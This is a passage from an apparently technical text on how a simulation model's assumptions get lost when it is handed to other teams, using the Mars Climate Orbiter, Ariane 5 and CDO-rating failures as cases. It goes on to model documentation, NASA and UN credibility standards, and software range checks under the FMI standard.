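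The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels. Sunlight pushing on its lopsided solar panel gradually sped up the wheels, and small thrusters occasionally had to fire so they could slow down. Each firing also nudged the spacecraft off its path. Software on the ground calculated the size of the nudge and wrote it to a file for the navigators. This calculation was a small world model of the spacecraft's response to a firing.

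The two organizations' written specification required the file to use newton-seconds, the metric unit of impulse. According to the Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board's *Phase I Report* (1999), the software wrote pound-force-seconds instead. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' program modeled each thruster firing at only about 22% of its real effect. The numbers were correct in pound-force-seconds, so better data about the thrusters wouldn't have helped.

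The wrong unit need not have been fatal. A better-informed team could have caught it, but several other facts also failed to reach the navigators:

- The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft every day to cancel the effect of sunlight on the wheels, then decided that this was unnecessary. They didn't tell the navigators.
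- The spacecraft also calculated the effect of each firing on board, in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth. The navigators didn't learn of this until long after launch. The board thought that an early comparison between these figures and the tracking data might have exposed the error.
- A different navigation team had worked on the mission during development and testing. The team that flew it joined shortly before launch, after the design reviews, and took no part in testing the ground software. It seems to have assumed that the spacecraft was much like Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier one with symmetrical panels.

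The navigators had evidence of a fault for months. For the first four months of the flight, the files had formatting errors, so the navigators made their own estimates from emails listing when the thrusters fired. They began using the files in April 1999 and saw within a week that the files understated the effect of the firings. They couldn't tell by how much, because they could measure the spacecraft's speed only along the line between it and Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly across that line. They discussed the problem by email but didn't file the formal report that would have obliged someone to resolve it.

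In mid-September the navigators ordered a course correction that should have brought the spacecraft to within 226 kilometers of Mars. Over the next week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometers, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 kilometers. The lowest altitude the spacecraft could survive was 80 kilometers. When investigators recalculated the path with the right units, they got an altitude of 57 kilometers.

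NASA lost contact with the orbiter on September 23. On September 27, the navigators met with the spacecraft's engineers to discuss the discrepancies, and two days later they had found the error without needing new measurements or a better model. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, the lab's director, Edward Stone, emphasized the failure to recognize and correct a simple mistake. The board took a similar view and listed eight contributing causes besides the unit error, including poor communication between the teams and a lack of end-to-end testing of the ground software.

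### Software that had worked on Ariane 4

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after its main engine ignited, and broke apart. The fault lay in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's software, though not a world model, worked only if the rocket moved in a certain way. The project had reused the system from the earlier Ariane 4 with almost no changes.

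The software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that can't hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 5 the number exceeded that limit, which caused an error, and the unit shut itself down as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

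The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reports that the software's builders had identified seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected four and left three unprotected, because protecting all seven would have put too much load on the unit's computer. They reasoned that those three either had physical limits or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the variable related to horizontal speed on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed five times as fast.

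The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this reasoning, even when the builders first made the decision. Ariane 4's safe flights showed that the limit was high enough for that rocket, but not that anybody had understood why. The Ariane 5 project therefore inherited the limit without an explanation that its engineers could compare with the new trajectory.

Information was lost in both directions. The unit's specification didn't list the restrictions on its use, and the source code didn't explain why the three variables were left unprotected. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the supplier could have met every written requirement and still delivered a unit that would fail.

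The calculation that failed didn't need to run during the flight. It aligned the unit while the rocket stood on the launch pad. On earlier Ariane rockets, it continued for a while after ignition so that a late pause in the countdown wouldn't force the crew to repeat an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. This had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature because its launch sequence was different, but the project kept it so that the software would match that of the earlier rockets.

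Engineers also ran many simulated flights of Ariane 5 before the launch, with much of the real equipment connected, but they replaced the two inertial units with software modules that imitated them. The project had originally planned to include the real units but dropped that plan in 1992. Its reasons included doubts that the test electronics could produce precise enough signals and a belief that earlier tests had fully qualified the units.

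The board accepted the technical arguments for leaving the real inertial units out of the simulations but still thought the decision was a mistake, because the simulations were supposed to show whether the whole system worked together. Keeping the real units in would have been better, even with some loss of precision. A module can imitate an inertial unit's normal output very accurately and still lack the faulty conversion that causes the failure. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the real software in a simulation with the trajectory of the failed flight.

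### Deals built to pass a rating model

Unlike in the spaceflight cases, some people stood to gain from the error in the market for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is like an investment company that buys a pool of debts, often including bonds backed by mortgages, and pays for them by selling notes in slices. Holders of the top slice are paid first, so they lose money only if much of the pool defaults. A rating agency uses a model to simulate defaults in the pool and calculate how large the top slice can be and still deserve the best rating, AAA. Investors accept lower interest on AAA notes, so a deal's arrangers have a reason to want that slice as large as possible.

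*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how arrangers worked with this model. They had free access to the agencies' software and often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating. Investors usually bought a deal on the condition, set in its prospectus, that it obtained certain ratings. If a deal fell short, the arrangers could change the sizes of the slices, or pay a small fee to break their contract with the agency and try another.

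Here the arrangers received the complete model, so they didn't lack information about it. The assumption at risk was that the debts in a pool behaved like the debts the agencies had learned from. Suppose that half the bonds with a certain rating have a 1% chance of defaulting in a year and the other half have a 3% chance. A model that assigns 2% to all of them is right on average. If investors suspect which bonds are riskier, those bonds pay more interest. An arranger who wants income for the deal, and knows that the model treats all the bonds alike, will buy the riskier half. The model's figure is then a third too low for this pool, though nobody has changed the model. An automatic search that favored driving styles with overestimated scores would select in the same way.

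Griffin and Tang set out to measure something else, namely how far the final ratings departed from the model. They studied 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, not all of them backed by mortgages, using data from one of the three major agencies. On average, the AAA slice was larger than the model allowed by 12.1% of the whole deal. The agency adjusted the slice upward in 84% of cases. The adjustments were largest where the model was strictest:

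| Deals, ranked by the AAA share the model allowed | AAA share in the model | Adjustment | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Highest fifth | About 85% | About zero | 85.3% |

Neither the experience of a deal's managers nor insurance and other protections for investors explained the adjustments. The agency also seems to have used a weaker default standard than the one it reported. Of the AAA deals that closed before April 2007, only 1.4% met its standard for AAA, and more than nine in ten met only the standard for AA, the next rating down. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA slices would have averaged BBB, a much lower rating, if the agency had followed both its model and its standard. The version published in the *Journal of Finance*, Griffin and Tang (2012), again found frequent upward adjustments, and found that deals with larger adjustments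 were later downgraded more severely.

The agency often overrode the model, and Griffin and Tang found that the model's output was more accurate than the assigned ratings. The ratings therefore can't be explained only by arrangers outwitting the model. The arrangers were also dealing with people who could change the model's answer and whose agency had competitors. Columbia's analysts had likewise used their judgment to soften a worrying result from a model.

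Competition seems to have mattered. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* compares the assumptions of the rating agencies Moody's and S&P and finds that an agency made upward adjustments when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. AAA slices rated by both agencies defaulted more often than those rated by only one. This is hard to explain if arrangers merely shopped for the most generous rating, because a second agency's agreement should then have been a good sign.

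The agencies rejected the charge that they had bent their standards. Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, told Congress in October 2008 that virtually no one had anticipated what was happening. He also said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, had examined the agency and found no evidence that it compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang concede that the evidence of mishandling in that examination came mainly from a few embarrassing emails out of more than two million. A consistent upward adjustment can come from unwritten pressure or from sincere optimism, and their data can't separate the two.

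Griffin and Tang doubt that bad luck can explain the collapse. They cite a study of prices in a related market between 2003 and 2005, which implied that losses of 35% would occur about once in 763 years. This argument is weaker than their measurements, because the prices reflect what investors believed at the time, and the investors may have made the same mistake as the agencies.

Griffin and Tang's figures also don't measure how much arrangers gained by choosing debts to suit the model, only what the agency added to the model's output. They cite other work on changes in the mortgages themselves, including looser lending standards, fraud, and a growing reliance on "hard" information, meaning facts that fit on a form, such as a credit score. If lenders can sell any loan that looks acceptable on the form, they have less reason to find out anything else about the borrower. Loans with the same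 recorded figures may then be riskier than they used to be. This is plausible, and it would have made the models worse as people relied on them more, but the evidence on adjustments doesn't measure it.

### What kind of assumption went missing

The four failures involve different kinds of assumption.

| Case | Kind of assumption | What had to be true | How the teams lost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | Range of validity | The debris is no larger than the test pieces | Analysts relied on the label "conservative", and a manager's summary left out the size ratio |
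| Mars Climate Orbiter | Meaning of a quantity | The file is in newton-seconds | The software didn't follow the specification, and nobody checked |
| Ariane 5 | Operating envelope | Horizontal speed stays low early in the flight | The supplier didn't state the limit, and the partners left out the new trajectory |
| Mortgage securities | Population | The debts resemble those the model's authors studied | Arrangers could choose debts and structure deals with the model in hand |

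The range of validity and the *operating envelope* are easy to confuse. An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to run, and designers use it to decide what they can leave out. A range of validity depends on where someone has compared a model with measurements. Crater might have been accurate for large pieces of foam, but nobody had tested it on any. The Ariane software was certain to fail above its limit, and engineers could have discovered the problem without an experiment by comparing that limit with the new trajectory.

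Even a perfect model can give wrong results if someone mistakes what a quantity means. More accurate measurements don't reveal the mistake unless somebody compares the result with an independent source, as the Mars navigators' experience shows. Such mistakes don't always involve units. Ariane's main computer, for example, read diagnostic output as flight data. Most failures involve more than one kind of lost assumption. The Mars navigators also expected far fewer thruster firings than occurred, which was a mistake about the operating envelope.

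The assumption about the population is the hardest of these to protect at a handoff. The builders of Crater could have written down the size of their test pieces, and the Ariane supplier could have stated the highest speed its software could handle. Those statements would have stayed true no matter what the receiving team did. But a statement that the model fits the current population of debts can be true at the handoff and become false because the recipients act on the model, so the builders would have to check the debts again after the arrangers had started choosing them.

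A new policy can do the same to the builders' statement that their tests cover typical driving. The spaceflight cases can't show this effect. Crater's errors, for example, didn't affect where the foam struck Columbia.

### The handoffs that nobody investigated

These cases are well documented because they ended badly. The Ariane inquiry board remarked that in a program of that size, reviewers successfully deal with thousands of problems and potential failures. The Mars board acknowledged that mistakes happen on every spacecraft project and that projects usually catch them in time. Neither board counted the successes, so we can't tell how often a missing assumption leads to harm, or whether failed projects had worse documents than successful ones.

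Investigators also know the outcome before they begin. Once they know that a file contained the wrong units, they will notice every email that hinted at it. The navigators received those emails among many others, while their project was running three missions at once. The boards' accounts of what happened are reliable because the boards could check them against memory readouts, logs and recovered equipment, but their judgments about what somebody should have noticed deserve more caution.

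Unlike the spaceflight boards, Griffin and Tang had a sample that included deals with small adjustments as well as large ones, so they could compare the two. They found that the deals that departed further from the model did worse. Even this comparison has a weakness, because the agency made its largest adjustments to the deals its model assessed least favorably, and some of those might have done badly anyway.

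## Recording what a model was built and tested for

The builders of Crater and of the Ariane software knew facts that later users needed. Builders can address this by writing such facts down and handing them over with the model. A written record isn't always enough, as the specification for Mars Climate Orbiter showed, but without one the receiving team has nothing to compare its plans with.

### A record for the brake model

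The engineers who modeled the warehouse vehicle's brakes could fit the necessary facts on one page. Suppose their model is the textbook formula for stopping distance,

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $g$ is 9.81 m/s² and $\mu$ is a friction coefficient that stands for the combined effect of brakes, tires and floor. They fitted $\mu=0.6$ to stops from speeds between 0.5 and 2 meters per second. Their record might look like this, with every detail invented:

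| Entry | Brake model, version 1.3 |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Deciding where to paint stop lines in the aisles |
| Quantities | $d$ in meters, measured from the point where the brakes engage; $v$ in meters per second |
| Range of validity | 0.5 to 2 m/s; loads up to 500 kg; dry, level concrete; at least two minutes between stops |
| Omitted effects | Brake temperature, brake wear, slopes, the delay between a command and the brakes engaging |
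| Validation data | 60 stops by one vehicle, none of them used to fit $\mu$; full log attached |
| Uncertainty | 95% of those stops ended within 3 cm of the prediction |
| Known bad regions | Wet floors, where stops were up to 40% longer |
| Untested | Any speed above 2 m/s |
| Owner | A named brake engineer, who reviews new uses |

The planners want to drive at 4 m/s. The formula gives a stopping distance of 1.36 m, with no sign that it is wrong. If hard, frequent stops heat the brakes until $\mu$ falls to 0.4, the vehicle needs 2.04 m and overshoots by 68 cm. The 3 cm in the record describes stops at the tested speeds, so it can't be used to estimate this error.

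Known bad regions and untested conditions need separate entries because the planners should respond to them differently. Wet floors are a known bad region, so the planners should keep the vehicle off them or ask for a model that covers them. Higher speeds are untested, so the planners could ask the owner for ten more test stops, which might show that the formula works well there.

The record gives the time between stops as well as the range of tested speeds, because a policy could overheat the brakes by stopping too often without ever exceeding those speeds. A stop from 4 m/s turns four times as much energy into heat as a stop from 2 m/s, so a vehicle that stops from 2 m/s every 30 seconds heats its brakes as much, on average, as one that stops from 4 m/s every two minutes.

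Even an accurate list of ranges can overstate what the engineers tested. If they drove heavy loads only slowly, the ranges for load and speed can both be correct even though nobody has tested a heavy load at high speed. A search for the most pallets per hour will favor that combination. Ten variables have 1,024 combinations of minimum and maximum values, far more than 60 stops can cover. Attaching the full test log takes almost no effort and lets the planners see which combinations are missing.

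The version number matters because new tires would change $\mu$. The record can't cover every question, so it also names the model's owner, which helps only if that person still has time and a budget for the model.

### The experimental frame

Bernard Zeigler's *Theory of Modelling and Simulation* (1976) formalizes a model's conditions of use with the *experimental frame*, which specifies the conditions under which someone observes a system or experiments with it. In Zeigler's account, any claim that the brake model is valid must specify the system and the frame.

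For a model that predicts a single number, the idea comes down to one inequality. Let $E$ be the set of experiments the frame allows, $M(x)$ the model's prediction for experiment $x$, $S(x)$ the real system's result and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance that the users accept. The model is valid in the frame if

$$|M(x)-S(x)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }x\in E.$$

The model is also valid for a new use that stays inside $E$, as long as that use can accept the same tolerance. The inequality doesn't cover a use that goes outside $E$, though the model might still be accurate there.

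In Zeigler's later work, a frame has three parts. A *generator* supplies the inputs, an *acceptor* checks that the experiment stays within the intended conditions, and a *transducer* turns the raw output into the quantity of interest. For the brake model, the generator is the test driver's schedule of speeds and loads, the acceptor is the engineer who discards a run because the floor was wet, and the transducer is the tape measure.

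In reinforcement learning, the policy becomes the generator, supplying brake commands and changing with every round of training. The test driver's schedule no longer limits what the model has to predict, so only the acceptor can keep a run within the engineers' conditions. After a handoff there may be no acceptor, because the engineer who threw out the bad runs does not work with the team that received the formula. A program can do this check if someone has written down the conditions.

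*The Experiment Model and Validity Frame in M&S* (Denil, Klikovits and colleagues, 2017) develops the related idea of a *validity frame*, which records the conditions under which a model adequately represents a system with respect to particular properties, and how to establish this by experiment. A receiving team could then repeat the experiments after the company changes the tires. Because a frame covers only particular properties, one that supports the brake model's stopping distances is not evidence that the model can predict brake wear, even at the same speeds.

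Neither kind of frame removes errors within the tolerance. An optimizer will still favor driving styles that benefit from a 3 cm error, but the benefit from each stop is limited.

### NASA's standard after Columbia

After the Columbia accident, a NASA team examined which of the investigation's findings applied to the whole agency. Its 2004 report, *A Renewed Commitment to Excellence*, called for a standard for models and simulations. NASA issued an interim version in December 2006 and a full one in July 2008. The current edition, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), contains 43 requirements.

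The standard distinguishes several kinds of model use. Besides the intended use, there is the *proposed use*, a specific application that somebody now wants. If an assessment finds the model sufficient for that application, the proposed use becomes an *accepted use*. The *actual use* is what people do with the model. Under the standard, somebody should have assessed Crater for large pieces of foam before relying on it for them.

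The standard also distinguishes a model's *domain of validation* from its *limits*. The domain of validation is the range in which the model is judged valid against a *referent*, which is whatever the engineers compared it with. The limits are wider and enclose all the inputs for which the model runs and produces results. People can extrapolate in the space between the two. A foam diameter of 6 inches was in that space for Crater, as 4 m/s is for the brake formula. An optimizer that can detect only whether the program runs will treat all of that space as usable.

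NASA allows the referent, which is what a model is compared with, to be the real system, a similar system or a more detailed simulation. A receiving team should therefore ask which referent the builders used. The model for the front edge of Columbia's wing had been compared with ice impacts.

Builders also simplify with a purpose in mind. The standard notes that any simplification is assumed not to significantly affect the model's intended uses. Leaving out brake temperature is reasonable for deciding where to paint stop lines, but a mistake when the planners use the formula to choose a driving style. The builders can't prevent this mistake by checking their work more carefully, because only the model's use has changed.

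The 2024 edition turned several recommendations into requirements. Projects must now record the units and coordinate frames of their models. A file in the wrong units led to the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. Projects must also record the data and software used in development, provide guidance on use, track defects, and update the record when the real system or the model changes.

### Who can judge credibility

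The same edition split NASA's credibility assessment into two parts, which suits a handoff. One part, the *capability assessment*, covers the model itself, and builders can complete it before they know who will receive the model. Its five factors are the origin of the data, verification (whether the program does what its specification requires), validation (whether the model matches reality well enough for its intended uses), technical review, and the management of development.

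The *results assessment* covers one application of the model. Its six factors include whether the model suits the proposed use, where the inputs came from, how uncertain the results are, and how much they change when the inputs change slightly. Most of this information can come only from the people who run the model. For example, the planners can find out in a minute, without the engineers' help, that lowering $\mu$ from 0.6 to 0.5 at 4 m/s lengthens the predicted stopping distance from 1.36 to 1.63 m.

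Each factor has a scale of levels. In the 2016 edition, the validation scale ran from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. A model reached level 2 if its key outputs agreed with data from a sufficiently similar system. Level 3 required agreement with the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 required that agreement over the system's full range of operation.

Those levels depend on how people operate the system, and a new policy may operate it differently. The optimizing team would need to know both the score and the range of levels it was measured over.

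NASA projects set minimum levels according to a model's *criticality*, which depends on how serious the decision's consequences are and how much the model influences the decision. Optimization can raise a model's criticality without any change to its code. For example, a brake model has only a modest influence when engineers use it to place a stop line and then test the line with a vehicle, but it almost entirely determines the result when a search selects the driving style from the model's predictions alone.

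The standard is a limited safeguard because a project must follow it only if the project's own directives require it, and NASA's technical authorities can approve exceptions. Engineers can also meet a requirement to record an activity by writing that they did not do it. Even so, a plain statement that nobody had checked the limit against flight data would have been very useful to the Ariane 5 project.

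NASA's handbook explaining the standard, approved in February 2026, added a short appendix on *use statements* and how they develop over a model's life (NASA, 2026). The handbook places the statement of intended use before anyone designs the model, and the assessment of a proposed use after release, just before someone runs it. Years may separate the two, and different people may write them. The handbook also has an outline for a user's guide, a list of possible caveats to results, and new guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

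This procedure suits an analyst who proposes one calculation at a time. An optimizer may try thousands of policies in an afternoon, too many for a reviewer to assess each as a separate use. The planners would do better to describe which settings the search may change, how far, for how many steps ahead, and what it will maximize. The brake engineer can then respond to "any speed up to 4 m/s, with any number of stops" before the search begins.

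### Virtual tests under the new UN driving rules

NASA wrote its standard mainly for its own projects, but carmakers will have to convince an outside authority that their simulators are credible. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that in June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet credibility criteria.

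The rules come in two forms. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle before sale. A parallel Global Technical Regulation also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. Under the notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months.

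A manufacturer has to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft global rules, explains that authorities would judge whether the test environments and the resulting evidence are suitable. They could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

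In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the engineer Elliot London says the draft would require manufacturers to document where each chain of simulation tools applies, along with its limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. They would also have to estimate numerical errors and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. The list is similar to the page for the brake model. London's employer sells driving simulators and has an interest in making the duty sound heavy, but other sources support the central point. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a proposal from June that the global rules require documenting each toolchain's scope and identifying its limitations.

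An earlier United Nations regulation on driver assistance took a similar approach. Its annex on the credibility of virtual tools covers five properties: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces data, how sound its data and algorithms are, how well its users are trained and managed, and whether it fits its purpose.

Unlike NASA, the UN sets no scale of levels for the new rules. London reports that the rules require quality in proportion to the risk but no particular degree of realism. Each authority must therefore use a good deal of its own judgment. In mid-2026 the UN's working party was still restructuring its draft guidance on what evidence manufacturers should provide, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that when officials discussed extending the approach of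 Regulation 185 to other vehicle rules, the matters they left open included credibility levels and safety margins.

The rules require manufacturers to define the conditions in which their system is supposed to drive, such as road types, weather and speed limits. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes provisions that require tests to reasonably cover those conditions and their boundaries. Assessors look at virtual, track and road tests together, so a manufacturer can fill a gap in one with evidence from another. This coverage describes where someone has tested the vehicle, so it differs from NASA's domain of validation, which describes where a model is accurate. A manufacturer could cover every condition in simulation and still learn little if the simulator is wrong in some of them.

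The simulator's supplier often has the information a carmaker needs. London expects suppliers to provide part of the evidence, and describes documenting each component's tests, valid ranges and known limitations. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) sets out such a document for models of cameras and other sensors. The document is meant to show that the sensor model is credible within the simulator where it runs, so a carmaker that moves the model to another simulator would need new evidence.

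The credibility criteria concern testing. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, describes the relevant part of the draft as covering the system and environment that a manufacturer used to qualify the vehicle's safe operation. A simulator used only to train the driving policy doesn't fit that description. The rules still cover training in part, because manufacturers also need an audited safety management system that covers development. But those audits examine how a company manages safety, not whether each training simulator is credible.

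This division is reasonable to the extent that tests can reveal a bad driver produced by a poor training simulator. They may fail to do so when a manufacturer trains and tests in the same simulator, since the policy may have learned to benefit from errors that the test repeats. Track and road tests guard against this, but they are slow and cover far fewer situations. A manufacturer would therefore do well to tell the assessors which simulators it trained the policy in.

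### Whether teams write and read these documents

The best evidence on documentation comes from machine learning, where *model cards* have been common for several years. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as short documents that give a trained model's intended uses, test results and limitations. They closely resemble the page for the brake model.

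In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analyzed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Authors filled in the training section most often, in about three-quarters of the cards. Fewer than a fifth of the cards had a section on limitations, and about as few had one on evaluation, though a receiving team needs these two sections most. Many models on the site are hobby projects, so a paid supplier would probably provide more documentation than these figures suggest.

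Interviews with 14 people at one large technology company suggest why this happens. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) report that the participants' documentation was mostly ad hoc, and that they often had trouble working out what someone unfamiliar with a dataset would need to know. A template with an empty box for "omitted effects" doesn't solve this problem, because builders can't fill it in without anticipating how another team will use their model.

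Poor documentation often causes problems for the team that receives the work. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States about data problems that grew worse as a project went on. Of the 53, 92% had experienced at least one. Poor documentation between organizations was a cause in about a fifth of cases. Some teams guessed at what inherited data meant and later had to discard it or collect it again. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2022), Nahar, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 45 people from 28 organizations and also found that documentation was among the main sources of trouble between teams.

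There is much less evidence on whether recipients read the documents and act on them. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and saw a moderate rise in downloads afterward. This shows that a card can attract users, but not that they respect the limitations it lists. *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (Boyd, 2021) reports a small experiment that came closer to the question. Engineers worked with a problematic dataset, and those who had a document describing it were better at noticing the problems. The session was arranged for the experiment, with no deadline or manager waiting for results.

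These studies concern trained models and datasets, so they are only indirect evidence about physics simulators. Simulation engineers have a longer history of validating their models, and some answer to regulators. But the warning from Columbia's analysts didn't reach the people in charge. A team that receives a record would be wise to assume that most of its members won't read it.

### Assumptions the builders didn't notice

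The most serious objection to these records is that builders can't list assumptions they don't know they are making. Suppose the brake engineers spent a few minutes measuring each stop by hand, so the brakes cooled down every time and nobody realized that temperature mattered. The entry for omitted effects would then mention slopes and wear but not heat, and the planners would trust it more because it looked complete.

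A record can also repeat the mistakes of the people who write it. The builders of the Mars thruster software presumably believed that it followed the specification, so if asked to record the units of their file, they might well have written newton-seconds.

One reply is that builders should record what they did, because they can do that without knowing what they assumed. The engineers in the example would never write "we assume cool brakes", but their test log has a time for every stop. A planner who compares the log with a proposed driving style will see that the tests left minutes between stops and the proposed style leaves seconds, even if neither team has thought about heat. This is a good reason to hand over raw logs along with any summary, since a summary keeps only the variables its author considered important.

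It may also help to treat any use the record doesn't cover as untested. The builders then don't need to foresee each danger, because anyone who wants to use the model in a new way has to show that it works there. But nobody can apply this rule literally, because every new situation differs from the tests in countless ways, including trivial ones like the color of the pallets in a warehouse. Deciding which differences matter takes the same expertise that the record was supposed to replace.

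The planners can get some of that expertise by showing the builders what they intend to do. An engineer who can't list every assumption behind a formula may still spot a problem in a concrete plan. For example, an engineer shown a schedule with a hard stop from 4 m/s every 20 seconds is quite likely to ask about the brakes. The engineers at ENEOS Materials reviewed their trained controller in a similar way. Meeting to discuss five sample trajectories may reveal more of these problems than another ten pages of documentation.

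None of this protects against a mistake that the builders and the planners share. Exposing one takes an independent source, as it did with the Mars file. If the brake engineers threw away their times and never measured a temperature, nobody can learn the effect of heat from the record or from the engineers, so someone will have to drive the vehicle hard and measure where it stops.

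## Turning written assumptions into checks that software enforces

Suppose the planners have read the page on the brake model and intend to follow it. Their search tries 10,000 driving styles and simulates 500 stops for each, so it calls the formula for stopping distance five million times. Most of the early calls use speeds below 2 m/s, the highest speed the engineers tested, but by the end most use 4 m/s. The planners don't notice because nobody reads the calls and the formula returns a plausible distance every time. The conditions on the page can only help here if they are written into the program, so that it can check every call against them.

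### Checks on each call

Checks on what a number means are the weakest. A program can attach a unit to every quantity and raise an error when pounds are added to newtons, but this could have saved Mars Climate Orbiter only if the thruster software had labeled its output with the unit it actually used. Similarly, a declared data type can show that a variable in Ariane's inertial reference system cannot hold a value above 32,767, but not that a new rocket will produce a larger one.

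Declared minimum and maximum values come closer to a range of validity. The brake engineers can attach limits of 0.5 and 2 m/s to the speed variable, but the limits have no effect until a program checks the speeds in use against them.

A stronger check raises an error when a call is out of range, and the planners then have to decide how to handle the error. One common choice, *clipping* the input to the nearest allowed value, is worse than having no check. With clipping, the brake formula would treat 4 m/s as 2 m/s and return a stopping distance of 0.34 m instead of 1.36 m, so the search would favor fast driving even more.

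It is safer to reject the driving style, or to end the simulated run at that point, as one team did when training controllers for a fusion device. Ending the run requires care with the reward, because a policy that loses points for every second on the road can lose fewer by speeding immediately to end its run. The program should also count the violations and report them, so that the planners can see, for example, that 2% of calls were out of range in the first hour and 60% in the last.

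An error that is harmless in training can be disastrous in operation, as when Ariane 5's inertial unit shut down. A real vehicle needs a safe fallback for when a check fails.

A model can also return an uncertainty value with each prediction. For a stop from 4 m/s, the formula might return a range from 1.36 to 2.04 m, which covers friction coefficients from 0.6 down to 0.4. Getting the range right is difficult. A popular method is to fit several models and measure how much their predictions differ. But if the engineers fit the brake formula five times to different halves of their 60 test stops, all five versions will probably give similar predictions at 4 m/s, because none of the stops involved hot brakes.

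These checks examine one call at a time, so they can't detect that the model has changed. The planners also need a *regression test*, which runs a fixed set of inputs through each new version and compares the outputs with stored ones. If new tires lower the friction coefficient from 0.6 to 0.5, the predicted stopping distance from 2 m/s rises from 0.34 to 0.41 m and the test fails. It also fails when the builders correct a mistake, so somebody has to find out why the output changed. The inputs should include situations that the current policy reaches, since two versions can give the same outputs on all the builders' old tests and differ elsewhere.

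### What a standard for exchanging models can carry

Engineers in many industries exchange simulators through the *Functional Mock-up Interface* (FMI), a free standard. The carmaker Daimler started its development to help suppliers and manufacturers exchange models, according to the Modelica Association's *FMI for ModelExchange and CoSimulation v2.0* (2014). More than 230 tools support FMI, according to the current version, the Association's *Functional Mock-up Interface Specification*. Builders pack a model into a ZIP file with a program, a machine-readable list of the model's variables and, if they wish, documents. The receiving software, called the *importer*, can be another simulator or an optimizer.

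The list of variables can hold much of the brake record. It gives each variable's type and, where the builders supply them, its unit and its minimum and maximum. The Modelica Association's *What are the new features of FMI 3.0?* explains that version 3.0 added more number types, partly to make exchanges safer. The list also states each variable's *causality*, the direction in which information flows. Speed is an input, stopping distance is an output and the friction coefficient is a parameter. If the optimizing team's search could adjust the friction coefficient, it would choose better brakes than the vehicle has. The builders can prevent this by declaring the coefficient constant, since the model must then return an error if the importer tries to set it.

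FMI is less strict about ranges. Minimum and maximum values describe the region for which the builders designed the model, but the model shouldn't rely on the importer to respect them. Solvers and optimizers often step outside a limit while they search and return within it later. The specification recommends checking ranges during prototyping but allows engineers to skip the checks for maximum performance. Teams using reinforcement learning will be tempted to skip them because training calls the model millions of times.

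Nearly every FMI function returns a status, so a model can still report a range violation by returning *discard*. The model then goes back to its state before the call, and the importer must either try other inputs or stop the simulation. The outputs of a discarded call are undefined, so an importer that ignores the status and reads them is treating invalid values as real data, as Ariane's main computer did with diagnostic output.

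The standard has no field for why a range holds. Docs.rs' *Struct RealAttributes*, which documents a programming library for FMI, lists eight attributes of a real-valued variable in version 2, including its unit, minimum, maximum and typical size, but none gives the reason for a limit. A maximum of 4 m/s could mean that the formula fails above that speed, that the vehicle can't go faster, or that the engineers tested nothing faster. The planners would respond differently to each. The builders can explain the limit in the attached documents, but the optimizer doesn't use them.

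Limits can also be lost when a model is transferred between tools. In a bug report to OpenModelica, an open-source modeling program, a user described a variable whose minimum and maximum were missing from the exported model. prostep ivip's *Fact Sheet*, from an industry association, lists further risks, including uneven support among tools and users who stay with old versions of the standard. A receiving team can test for missing limits by taking each limit in the written record, sending the model an input that violates it, and checking whether that triggers an error or warning.

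### Turning the brake record into a contract

Two lines of the brake record, the range of validity and the uncertainty, are more useful together. In an *assume-guarantee contract*, the supplier of a component promises certain outputs only while stated assumptions about its inputs hold. For the brake model, the assumptions $A$ and the guarantee $G$ are

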